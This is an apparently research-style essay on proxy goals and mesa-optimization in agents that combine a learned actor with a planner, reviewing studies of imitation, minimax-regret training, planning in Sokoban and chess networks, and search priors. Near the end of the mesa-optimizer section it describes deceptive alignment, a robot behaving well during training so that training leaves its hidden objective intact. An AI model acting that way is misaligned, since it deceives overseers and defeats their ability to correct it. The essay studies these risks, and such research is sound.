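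This is probably the best evidence so far that copying a planner can produce something like a proxy goal, but it is weaker than the CoinRun result for two reasons. First, the expert had the whole route while the network got a single point, so missing information partly explains the network's behavior. Supplying three points and changing how the network processed them raised its driving score on one benchmark from 34 to 42 out of 100. Second, the network lost part of its skill when it stopped avoiding obstacles, whereas the CoinRun agent kept dodging enemies on its way to the wrong place.

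Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, largely removed the difference in information. Their network receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles and objects, and it copies a rule-based expert of the same kind. When they edited a scene to move a construction site to the opposite lane, the network still swerved as if the site were in its own. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it didn't react. They also rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees while it was waiting behind an obstacle, and the network abruptly planned to drive on at normal speed into oncoming traffic. The expert turns out only when the road is clear, so the training data showed cars turned this way only when it was safe to go.

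This network scored slightly higher on one benchmark than the expert it had copied (74.7 compared with 73), so the score didn't reveal these shortcuts. By the agents-and-devices test, though, a fixed reaction to traffic cones looks more like the behavior of a device than of an agent. Other failures of imitation don't involve goals. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a robot learned from ten recordings of a specialist controller and copied its accidental jitter along with its useful movements. The robot succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the specialist had always succeeded when it took over at the critical moment.

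*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix. The one general remedy is to keep collecting the expert's actions in the situations the learner reaches. This is expensive when the expert is a person, but easier with a planning agent because engineers can run the planner on any state.

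*Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) supports this approach. When the student chose the actions and the teacher only supplied the correct answers, the student matched the teacher better in unusual states and needed about a third as many steps to reach the teacher's level. But this wouldn't do much to correct an actor that heads for the pillar. In the first warehouse, such an actor ends up at the table in 998 of 1,000 episodes, so its own experience rarely brings it to a state where the planner would correct it.

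### Separating the goal from its proxy in training

The obvious remedy is to train on more situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found something similar with an agent that was meant to collect apples and, when monsters were present, shields. When trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this.

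Distillation doesn't have to preserve a misleading correlation, at least in a toy problem. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a student copied several experts, each trained on a different version of a pendulum-balancing task. With four versions, the student had already learned to ignore the irrelevant features.

Two percent isn't a safe threshold in general. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in three grid mazes modeled on Langosco and colleagues' games and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the proxy require different behavior. With ordinary training, agents in two of the mazes misgeneralized until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. The packing table, at 0.2%, is below all of these thresholds.

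A theorem also shows why ordinary training is vulnerable. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β the share after deployment. Let C be the reward an agent can lose in a separating level by pursuing the proxy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy is good enough for training to stop, yet pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls short of the best possible average reward there by more than βC. For an agent trained by reinforcement in the warehouse, α is 0.002, β is 0.5 and C is close to 1. Training that stops within 0.002 of the optimum could therefore produce a robot that loses about half the available reward in the second warehouse. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

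Their alternative is to minimize the worst case. Regret is the gap between the best reward obtainable in a level and the reward the policy actually gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the level, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training improves the policy on those levels. A robot that heads for the pillar has almost no regret when the table is beside the pillar and a regret near 1 when the table has moved, so the adversary would keep choosing levels with a moved table, however rare they were at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on the true goal, for every mix of the levels available to the adversary.

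Real adversaries have to find the separating levels and estimate the regret, and both are hard. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, every version of the method worked with 1% separating levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version could edit levels and knew the best possible score for each. It was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze, where an agent rarely gets a high score by chance. If separating levels never came up and the edits couldn't create them, the method had none to train the agent on.

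Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) found the same limit in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They showed GPT-4 recordings of the cheese-seeking mouse, and in 80% of queries it recognized that the cheese and its location could not be told apart as goals. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs in mazes with randomly placed cheese, and trained the mouse further in the original mazes using a reward based on GPT-4's preferences. This improved the mouse's performance in 7 of 10 settings, but it didn't help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same spot.

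Minimax-regret training might suit a planning agent better than an ordinary one, because it requires knowing the best achievable score, which is hard to determine but which the planner can estimate. Engineers could set up a layout with the table away from the pillar, let the actor and the planner each propose a route, and compare the two routes under the written cost function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models as one way to generate training situations, so the layouts wouldn't all have to be built. Nobody seems to have tried this combination. It would depend on the world model and the cost function both being accurate in layouts unlike any in the world model's training data.

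## Can the actor learn to plan for itself?

An actor can head for the orange pillar without planning. But training might produce an actor with its own planner, which works out routes and evaluates them by its own standard. Such an actor would be a mesa-optimizer. If its standard were wrong, it could navigate to the wrong place even in buildings unlike any in its training data.

The worry that an actor will learn to plan toward its own objective combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the network plans, meaning that it works out future actions and their consequences before choosing the next one. The second is that it represents an objective and uses it to choose between plans. The third is that this objective differs from the training objective. Researchers have good evidence of planning in a few networks, much less evidence about objectives, and almost none of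 a serious mismatch between the learned and training objectives.

### When training favors a network that searches

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that acting well in a complicated environment takes a certain amount of search, which either the training algorithm or the network can do. The training algorithm can find good rules of thumb in advance and store them in the weights, or it can produce a network that searches for a good action each time it acts. They measure search in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

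They describe the trade-off with a small model:

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x)) / N + x]

N is the number of different situations the network has to handle, each of which needs its own policy. P is the total amount of search that training does, which grows roughly with the number of training steps. The trained network does x bits of search each time it acts, and producing a network that can do this takes f(x) bits of the search done in training. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into rules of thumb and have to be divided among the N situations, while the network applies all x bits of its own search to the situation at hand. The best value of x, called x*, gives each situation the most search in total.

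Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, each bit of search by the network uses up 40 of them, and the network has time for at most 10 bits of search. If the robot works in 10 layouts, rules alone provide 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits per layout, which is better than the (1,000 − 400) / 10 + 10 = 70 from a network that searches as much as it can. With 200 layouts, rules alone provide only 5 bits per layout, while the searching network gets 600 / 200 + 10 = 13. In general, another bit of search is worthwhile if it uses fewer training bits than there are layouts.

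Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that what the network learns about one situation is useless in all the others. But a rule like "slow down at corners" helps in every warehouse, so the effective N is smaller than the number of layouts.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that training will favor networks with short descriptions. A list of every turn through a large maze is long, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze is short, so training could produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. Memory makes search easier because the network can store intermediate results and continue from them later. People in the environment may also make planning more likely to emerge, since a network that can predict how people pursue their goals may be able to reuse the same machinery to pursue its own.

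Other features of training make search less likely to develop. A limit on running time favors rules worked out in advance. Training also improves a network in small steps, so the network may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

### Does a built-in planner remove the need?

A planning agent already has a search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search, such as AlphaZero's, "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers" because it leaves the learned parts less searching to do. This is plausible for a network that always works alongside the planner, since comparing a few more action sequences adds little when the planner already compares thousands.

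The argument is weaker for a distilled actor, which has to match the planner's choices in Mode-1, when the planner isn't running. Suppose a pallet blocks the far end of aisle 3. The planner sends the robot down aisle 4 from the start, and the actor has to produce the same first step. The actor could store a rule for this pallet, but not for every combination of pallets, people and destinations in a large warehouse. The shortest description of all the planner's choices may be the planner itself, with its model of the warehouse, cost function and search procedure. Hard-coded search thus removes one reason for the actor to search but creates another, because the actor has to reproduce the results of that search.

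The actor can't fully copy the planner's search because it only has time for one pass through its network. At most, it could run a shallow search and rely on rules of thumb for the rest.

Whether the actor learns to plan probably depends on what engineers use it for. LeCun wants to compile skills that have become routine, and an actor that handles one routine skill faces few situations and must act quickly, so rules should be enough. Hubinger and colleagues likewise suggest keeping tasks narrow to make mesa-optimizers less likely. A single large actor that covers hundreds of tasks and has a memory would meet most of their conditions for a mesa-optimizer to arise.

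The time limit could also make the problem worse in an actor that does search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can reduce the computation a mesa-optimizer needs by giving it a proxy that is easy to evaluate. For the warehouse robot, "distance to the pillar" is easier to compute than "parcels on the packing table". A strict time limit would therefore make an internal planner less likely to emerge, but any that did emerge would be more likely to have a proxy goal.

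### Planning inside Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a separate world model or search procedure. The network has a memory that carries over between moves. The paper counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

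To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

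Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network used these routes. In specially built levels, the player could take either a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They changed the activations to represent "never step here" on the short path and to point the player toward the long one. The network then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size did this about 30% of the time. The same method rerouted a box less reliably, in 56% to 81% of attempts.

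Extra time also improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes they decoded predicted its later actions steadily better. During training, the network started to benefit from extra time at about the point when the researchers could first decode its plans with the probes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another network of the same type. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. A high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because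 erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, roughly one square per step of computation. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the dead end, which lets another route grow from the last junction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through it. If two complete routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The team found similar channels and connections in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

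Training favored search in these networks, by Hubinger and colleagues' account. They trained on 900,000 levels, and the network has only 1.28 million parameters, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues. That is fewer than two parameters per level, so the network could hardly have memorized a solution to each. The slides also report that the agent paces in circles before it touches a box, which gives the network more time to compute. The network learned to do this even though every step lowers the score by 0.1 points. A time limit on each decision may therefore not prevent search in an actor with a memory, since the actor can spread the search over several decisions.

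Sokoban is a favorable case, though, because the network has a cell for every square of the board and can lay out a plan square by square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a more ordinary network trained on Sokoban. But they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without such a convenient layout.

### Networks that learn from a searcher

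The Sokoban networks learned from rewards, whereas LeCun's actor learns by copying a planner. Some chess networks are a closer match because researchers trained them on the output of search programs. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network would probably have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well without built-in search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built such a network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion possible moves in positions from human games. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During a game, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games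 against people on the website Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data.

The network still played much worse than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711, so it would be expected to score about 9% of the points against its teacher. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 rating points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach." They measured how well a network can imitate a search but didn't examine its internals, so it might be searching or just using very good rules of thumb.

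In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. They examined its policy network, which proposes moves, without the search that normally goes with it. The network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it is a distilled actor in much the same sense as LeCun's. It has no memory in these experiments and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

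Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Because the network stores information separately for each square of the board, they could replace what it had computed for one square with what it computed for a slightly different position. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, the network's preference for the correct first move fell by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Changes to most other squares had much less effect. A simple probe could also predict the second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

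This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but it covers only one line of play, and a search also has to compare alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for such comparison with 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network favor the first move of the other, as expected if it compares where the lines lead. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but he cautions that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

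### When a copied network ignores its own look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network sometimes computes the right move and then plays another. They passed the activations from each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not at the end. They call these forgotten puzzles, and almost half of them end in checkmate.

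The look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The difference comes in the last layers, which increasingly favor protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves giving up a piece, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When the team changed the activations near the end to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of them. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, but it solved more overall.

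To check whether the network had learned from faulty search results, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network would have received the right answer if these positions had come up in training, but they are so rare that they probably never did. Protecting the king and keeping one's pieces usually works, so training led the network to favor cautious moves, even where the search would sacrifice a piece.

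This is direct evidence that a network can copy a search well on average and still depart from it systematically. Engineers also couldn't predict what an actor will do just from finding a planner inside it. A warehouse actor could work out the detour around the person and still go straight ahead because a stronger habit overrode the plan. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for caution, and they ran their causal tests on only one version of Leela.

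### What are these networks planning for?

| Study | Does the network plan? | Does it represent an objective? | Does the objective differ from the training one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | It seems to evaluate plans, but the study doesn't identify an objective | Not tested |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes, with much of the mechanism known | Partly: the strongest route wins | Slightly |
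| Ruoss and colleagues, chess | Unknown | It predicts the chance of winning, as trained | Not tested |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | It looks ahead along one line | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz, chess | It appears to compare two lines | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | It looks ahead, but sometimes ignores the result | It has a preference for safe play, which may not be an objective | It departs from the search in rare positions |

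Taufeeque and colleagues make the strongest claims. They say their work shows that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", and that the network's learned value function differs from the reward "in benign ways." The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so it favors short solutions. But the network's plan channels don't represent how long a route is. The network usually takes the shorter route only because its plan grows at a limited speed, so the shorter route is complete first.

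They tested this with a level that had one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with the last two squares missing so that neither had a head start. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. This suggests the network's preference is closer to favoring the plan it finishes first than to favoring the shortest plan.

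This has the structure of a proxy goal, but the researchers had to write half-finished plans into the network's memory to separate the two standards. The mistake is also minor, since six extra steps lose 0.6 points and solving the level earns 10. It is also debatable whether the network has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires the objective to be explicitly represented. The network's preference comes from how routes grow and suppress one another, and nothing in it appears to score complete plans and compare the scores.

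The CoinRun agent pursued a more seriously wrong goal, but nobody has shown that it planned. So the best evidence of internal planning and the best evidence of wrong goals come from different networks. An actor that planned internally and had a wrong goal would be more dangerous than either network, because it could find new ways to reach that goal when engineers blocked the old ones. No published experiment seems to have found both in an actor distilled from a planner.

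Hubinger and colleagues also describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training only so that training won't change its objective. In their example, training is meant to teach a robot to go to corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can change the robot only after the first two episodes, so it can go to B three times if it first goes to A twice, whereas if it goes to B at once, training corrects it and it never goes there again. To do the same, the pillar-seeking actor would need an objective that extends beyond the current training step, a representation that training is steering it toward the table, and an expectation that this will stop. Ordinary distillation does little to produce any of these, because the loss compares one action at a time with the planner's, and camera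 images of a warehouse contain little information about training. A large pretrained network adapted into an actor might already have some of that information. None of the Sokoban or chess studies reports deceptive alignment, and nobody seems to have observed it in an actor that learned from a planner.

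## Which one decides when the actor and the planner run together?

Most agents that have both an actor and a planner use them in the same decision. The actor proposes actions, and the planner searches for improvements on them. AlphaZero works this way, as do TD-MPC2 and its relatives. LeCun's 2022 paper also suggests using the actor's output as the planner's first proposal. Starting from sensible actions saves computation because the planner doesn't have to find them itself, but it also gives the actor influence over decisions that the planner seems to make.

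Suppose the actor that learned to head for the orange pillar is now in the second warehouse, where the packing table is at the other end of the hall. This time the planner is running, and the written cost favors the table. Where the robot goes depends on how much weight the combined system gives the actor's suggestion.

### Weighing habit against search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out this weight for AlphaZero and similar programs. In each simulation, AlphaZero tries the action with the highest value of

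Q(a) + c × prior(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the search value, the average outcome the search has found so far after action a, and higher is better. The policy prior, prior(a), is the probability the actor gives to that action, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior that the search has seldom tried.

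AlphaZero's designers devised this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues proved that the share of tries each action receives approximates the solution to a well-known kind of problem, which is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximize

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × Σ prior(a) log(prior(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the expected search value. The second is a divergence, which grows as y takes probability away from the actor's favorites. The multiplier λ sets the strength of the actor's pull:

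λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

Here |A| is the number of available actions. When the simulation budget N is large, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations roughly halves it.

At the best y, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain. The marginal value of probability, Q(a) + λ × prior(a) / y(a), must therefore be the same for every action. If α stands for that common value, then

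y(a) = λ × prior(a) / (α − Q(a))

and α is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

In an example from the second warehouse, the actor gives a probability of 0.99 to turning toward the pillar and 0.01 to turning toward the table. The search values are 0.4 for the pillar, because the robot would have to turn back later, and 0.6 for the table. With c = 1.25 and 10 simulations, λ is 1.25 × √10 / 12 = 0.329, and α is 0.734. The probability of turning toward the table is then 0.329 × 0.01 / (0.734 − 0.6), or about 2.5%. The last column repeats the calculation for an actor with no preference.

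| Simulations | λ | Probability of the table, prior 1% | Probability of the table, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.329 | 2.5% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.170 | 19% | 73% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 78% | 90% |

With 10 simulations, the robot heads for the pillar 39 times out of 40, even though the search has correctly rated the table as better. It doesn't choose the two equally often until about 146 simulations. So when the search budget is small, the actor's habit determines where the robot goes, and an engineer who reads the cost function and the search values would wrongly predict that it goes to the table.

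Even with a large search budget, the written cost only partly determines the decision, because the search values come partly from the critic's learned estimates. Newer versions of the search change the formula but still combine the prior with the values the search has found. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes GumbelAlphaZero as choosing its search path this way.

### Does enough search correct any actor?

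A defender of planning could reply that more search corrects an actor's bad habits, since the table shows the actor's influence shrinking as the budget grows. The formula supports an even stronger reply. Once λ is smaller than the gap between the two values (0.2 here), the better action gets a probability of at least 1 − λ/0.2, however small its prior. With 800 simulations, the better action would still get 78% if the actor gave it a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%.

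However, this calculation assumes that the search has both values from the start, and a real search learns an action's value only by trying it. In the procedure Grill and colleagues describe, an untried action starts at the lowest value found so far. If that value is 0, turning toward the table scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.01 × √N, which exceeds the pillar's 0.4 plus a small bonus only after about 1,200 simulations. With a budget of 800, the search never tries turning toward the table, so that action's share is zero instead of 78%.

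The delay continues after the first try, because AlphaZero chooses its move by how many times the search has tried each one. Once the search finds that the table is worth 0.6, it needs roughly another 1,200 simulations for the table to catch up. With a prior of 0.1%, the first try comes only after about 104,000 simulations. The actor therefore has the most influence over which actions the search compares, and a high prior on a bad action does less harm than a near-zero prior on a good one.

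Actions that the search neglects can also stay neglected, because the actor trains on the search results. Grill and colleagues point out that this training improves the prior only for actions the search has tried at least once. AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior during training, which helps, but *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* still identifies unvisited actions as a reason AlphaZero's network can fail to improve. The paper proposes drawing the first actions without replacement, so that the search can't use all its simulations on one action.

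Grill and colleagues instead calculate y(a) directly from the search values, without counting tries. This removes the delay between discovering a good action and choosing it, but an action the search hasn't tried still has no value of its own to put into the formula. They tested the method on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which plans with a learned world model instead of the rules of the game. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, their version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two became comparable at about 24.

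Some designers deliberately bar the agent from taking any action that its search hasn't visited. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) does this because the value of an untried action is a guess and one bad move can be fatal. This is sensible for a robot near a cliff, but it also means that the agent can't take a good action if the actor never proposes it to the search.

Large action spaces make this worse. Grill and colleagues also ran a simulated cheetah with six controls and five settings for each, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Their largest budget of 50 simulations could not cover these, so they had to have the network treat each control separately. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* that when the actions can't all be listed, a planner can consider only a small sample of them. If the sample is 20 draws from the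 actor, an action with a prior of 1% is missing from it 82% of the time, and running more simulations on the other actions won't add it.

Time also limits the search. A robot that must decide within a tenth of a second and needs 2 milliseconds per simulation can run only 50, which leaves the table at 19% even on the favorable assumption that the search knows both values. The reply about more search is correct for an agent with unlimited time and a complete list of actions, but the actor was trained because the agent has neither.

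### Planners that adjust a movement

A robot arm has no list of moves to count, so its planner usually samples whole sequences of movements. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a widely used planner that looks three steps ahead and scores 512 candidate sequences in each round. The actor supplies 24 of these, and the planner draws the other 488 at random around its current best guess. The planner then averages the best 64, giving more weight to higher scores, and uses the result as its guess for the next round. It stops after six rounds.

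The actor proposes only 24 of the 512 candidate plans, under 5%, but how much those 24 matter depends on how many controls the robot has. As a rough test, suppose a plan is useful only if every number in it falls in the correct half of its range. A robot with 2 controls needs 6 numbers for three steps, so about one random sequence in 64 is useful, and the planner's own 488 sequences should include seven or eight of these. The simulated dog in the TD-MPC2 experiments has 38 controls and needs 114 numbers, which lowers the chance to one in 2¹¹⁴. The only useful candidates in the first round are then likely to be the actor's, unless the previous plan was already good.

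The previous plan matters because the planner shifts it forward by one step at each decision and searches around the result, which is called a warm start. If the robot has been walking toward the pillar, its starting guess is to keep doing so. Small changes to that plan may all make it worse, even when turning around would be much better. The plan is then at a local minimum of the cost, and the search refines the walk to the pillar.

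The actor also affects how plans are scored. Three steps are too few to judge most plans, so the critic estimates what comes afterward. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) write out this step for the TD-MPC family. The critic evaluates the last predicted state together with the action the actor would take there, and its training also assumes that the actor carries on from that point. If the table is ten steps away, the planner therefore scores a plan that sets off toward it as if the agent would take three steps toward the table, then turn around and go to the pillar, as the actor would. The planner scores all 512 candidates this way, including the 488 that the actor didn't propose.

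There is evidence that the actor doesn't fully determine the plan. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) argue in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* that the actor and planner in TD-MPC2 are unlikely to settle on the same local optimum, especially when there are many controls. This mismatch causes the actor divergence that Zhan and colleagues set out to fix, which wouldn't arise if the two made the same choices.

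But engineers have good reasons to reduce the disagreement. Serra-Gomez and colleagues trained actors to choose actions that the critic values and that stay close to the planner's, and varied the weight on closeness. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the typical return was 255 for TD-MPC2, which gives closeness no weight, 744 for their version with a heavy weight, and 590 for pure imitation of the planner. They warn that copying the planner too closely can trap the actor in a poor solution early on. The actor's proposals would then keep steering the planner back to that solution.

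These methods move the actor toward the planner. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) cites an earlier design that does the reverse, constraining the planner to stay near the actor, but rejects it because restricting the search inevitably harms exploration. The constraint would also make the planner a weaker check on the actor.

### How much planning changes the result

The formulas show how far a planner could depart from its actor, but not how much the departures matter in practice. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by removing search from different parts of MuZero. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, control of simulated bodies and Go on a small board. They scaled scores so that 0 matches an untrained network and 100 matches the full system.

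| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, except for a single step of lookahead in training | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To compute the actor's training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit comes from search during training. After training, the actor alone keeps about 90% of the full system's score, and only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, strongly need the planner. Training didn't need deep search either, and looking two steps ahead produced a reasonably good actor even in Go. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) built an agent that acts directly from its policy network, without deep search, and matched MuZero on Atari.

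These results don't show that it is safe to switch the planner off after training, because Hamrick and colleagues mostly tested agents on the agents' training tasks. Similarly, in the first warehouse, the actor and the planner agree in 99.8% of episodes, so the score would be almost the same whichever one was in charge.

One of their experiments is closer to the second warehouse. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned world model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance fell sharply with more. When they replaced the world model with the real game, search helped somewhat more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes. The agents failed because they lacked skill, so we can't infer from this experiment how search would affect a competent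 actor with a proxy goal. But the result is evidence against the hope that a planner can compensate for an actor and critic that don't generalize to a new environment.

More search didn't reliably help on the familiar tasks either. With 625 simulations, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points below the normal system's. The extra simulations probably explore futures that won't happen, because the world model's errors compound.

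### Why engineers can't just remove the prior

If the actor's suggestions are the problem, having the planner ignore them and treat all actions alike can still make performance much worse. Hamrick and colleagues tested a version of this in trained agents, using a search that expands every option evenly and picks the one with the highest value. Performance dropped sharply, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, using five simulations to try each of the five possible actions once and then choosing the one with the highest estimated value was far worse than following the actor. The critic's values were least reliable for actions that the actor rarely takes, so a search without the actor's suggestions kept finding bad moves with high estimated values.

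The same thing happens to the world model. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. From many starting states, they listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the rewards that the world model predicted with the real ones. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error, which makes sense because the world model learned from what the agent did.

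He and colleagues then let the agents plan with and without the actor's prior. They removed the critic from the search to isolate the effect of the world model. Without the prior, planning failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft. With the prior, planning did modestly better than the actor alone in both control tasks, but no better in Breakout. In the pole-balancing task, they also found smaller prediction errors in imagined sequences that followed the prior. The prior thus keeps the search among states that the world model predicts more accurately.

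Planning can still work when the search reaches unfamiliar states. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found many impossible positions in MuZero's search trees for the board game Gomoku, such as ones that continue after the game has ended. The images decoded from these positions are blurry, but the value estimates stay accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. This may be easier in board games, because a position that one side has already won still looks won after more moves.

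These findings give a reason to keep the prior in the pillar-seeking robot, even though a strong prior carries the actor's habit into the plan. With a weak prior, the search moves into parts of the hall where the world model's predictions may be wrong. Both problems arise because the actor and the world model learned from the first warehouse.

It may be possible to penalize unfamiliar plans without penalizing every departure from the actor's habits. In one experiment, Hansen and colleagues penalized any plan on which TD-MPC2's five critics disagreed, on the theory that disagreement signals unfamiliar states. This raised the average score of an agent trained on 80 tasks from 56.5 to 62.0, although a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1. Such a penalty would let the planner overrule the actor wherever the critics agree. It would help the robot only if they agree about the route to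 the table, and they may not, because their training data rarely included the table without the pillar beside it.

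## What does the planner optimize when part of its cost is learned?

If the designers removed the actor and gave the planner unlimited time to search, the planner would find the plan with the lowest total cost at every decision. But that total includes the critic's estimate of later costs, which is learned rather than written by the designers.

### The critic's share of the total

A planner that looks H steps ahead typically minimizes

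J = IC(s[1]) + γ IC(s[2]) + … + γ^(H−1) IC(s[H]) + γ^H V(s[H])

IC is the intrinsic cost, V is the critic's estimate of all the cost that follows state s[H], and γ is the discount on later costs. LeCun's formula adds the critic's output at every predicted state instead of only the last, which generally gives the critic more influence.

If every step has the same cost, the critic's share of the total is γ^H. A discount of 0.99 gives the following shares.

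| Steps the planner looks ahead | Critic's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 3 (as in TD-MPC2) | 97% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

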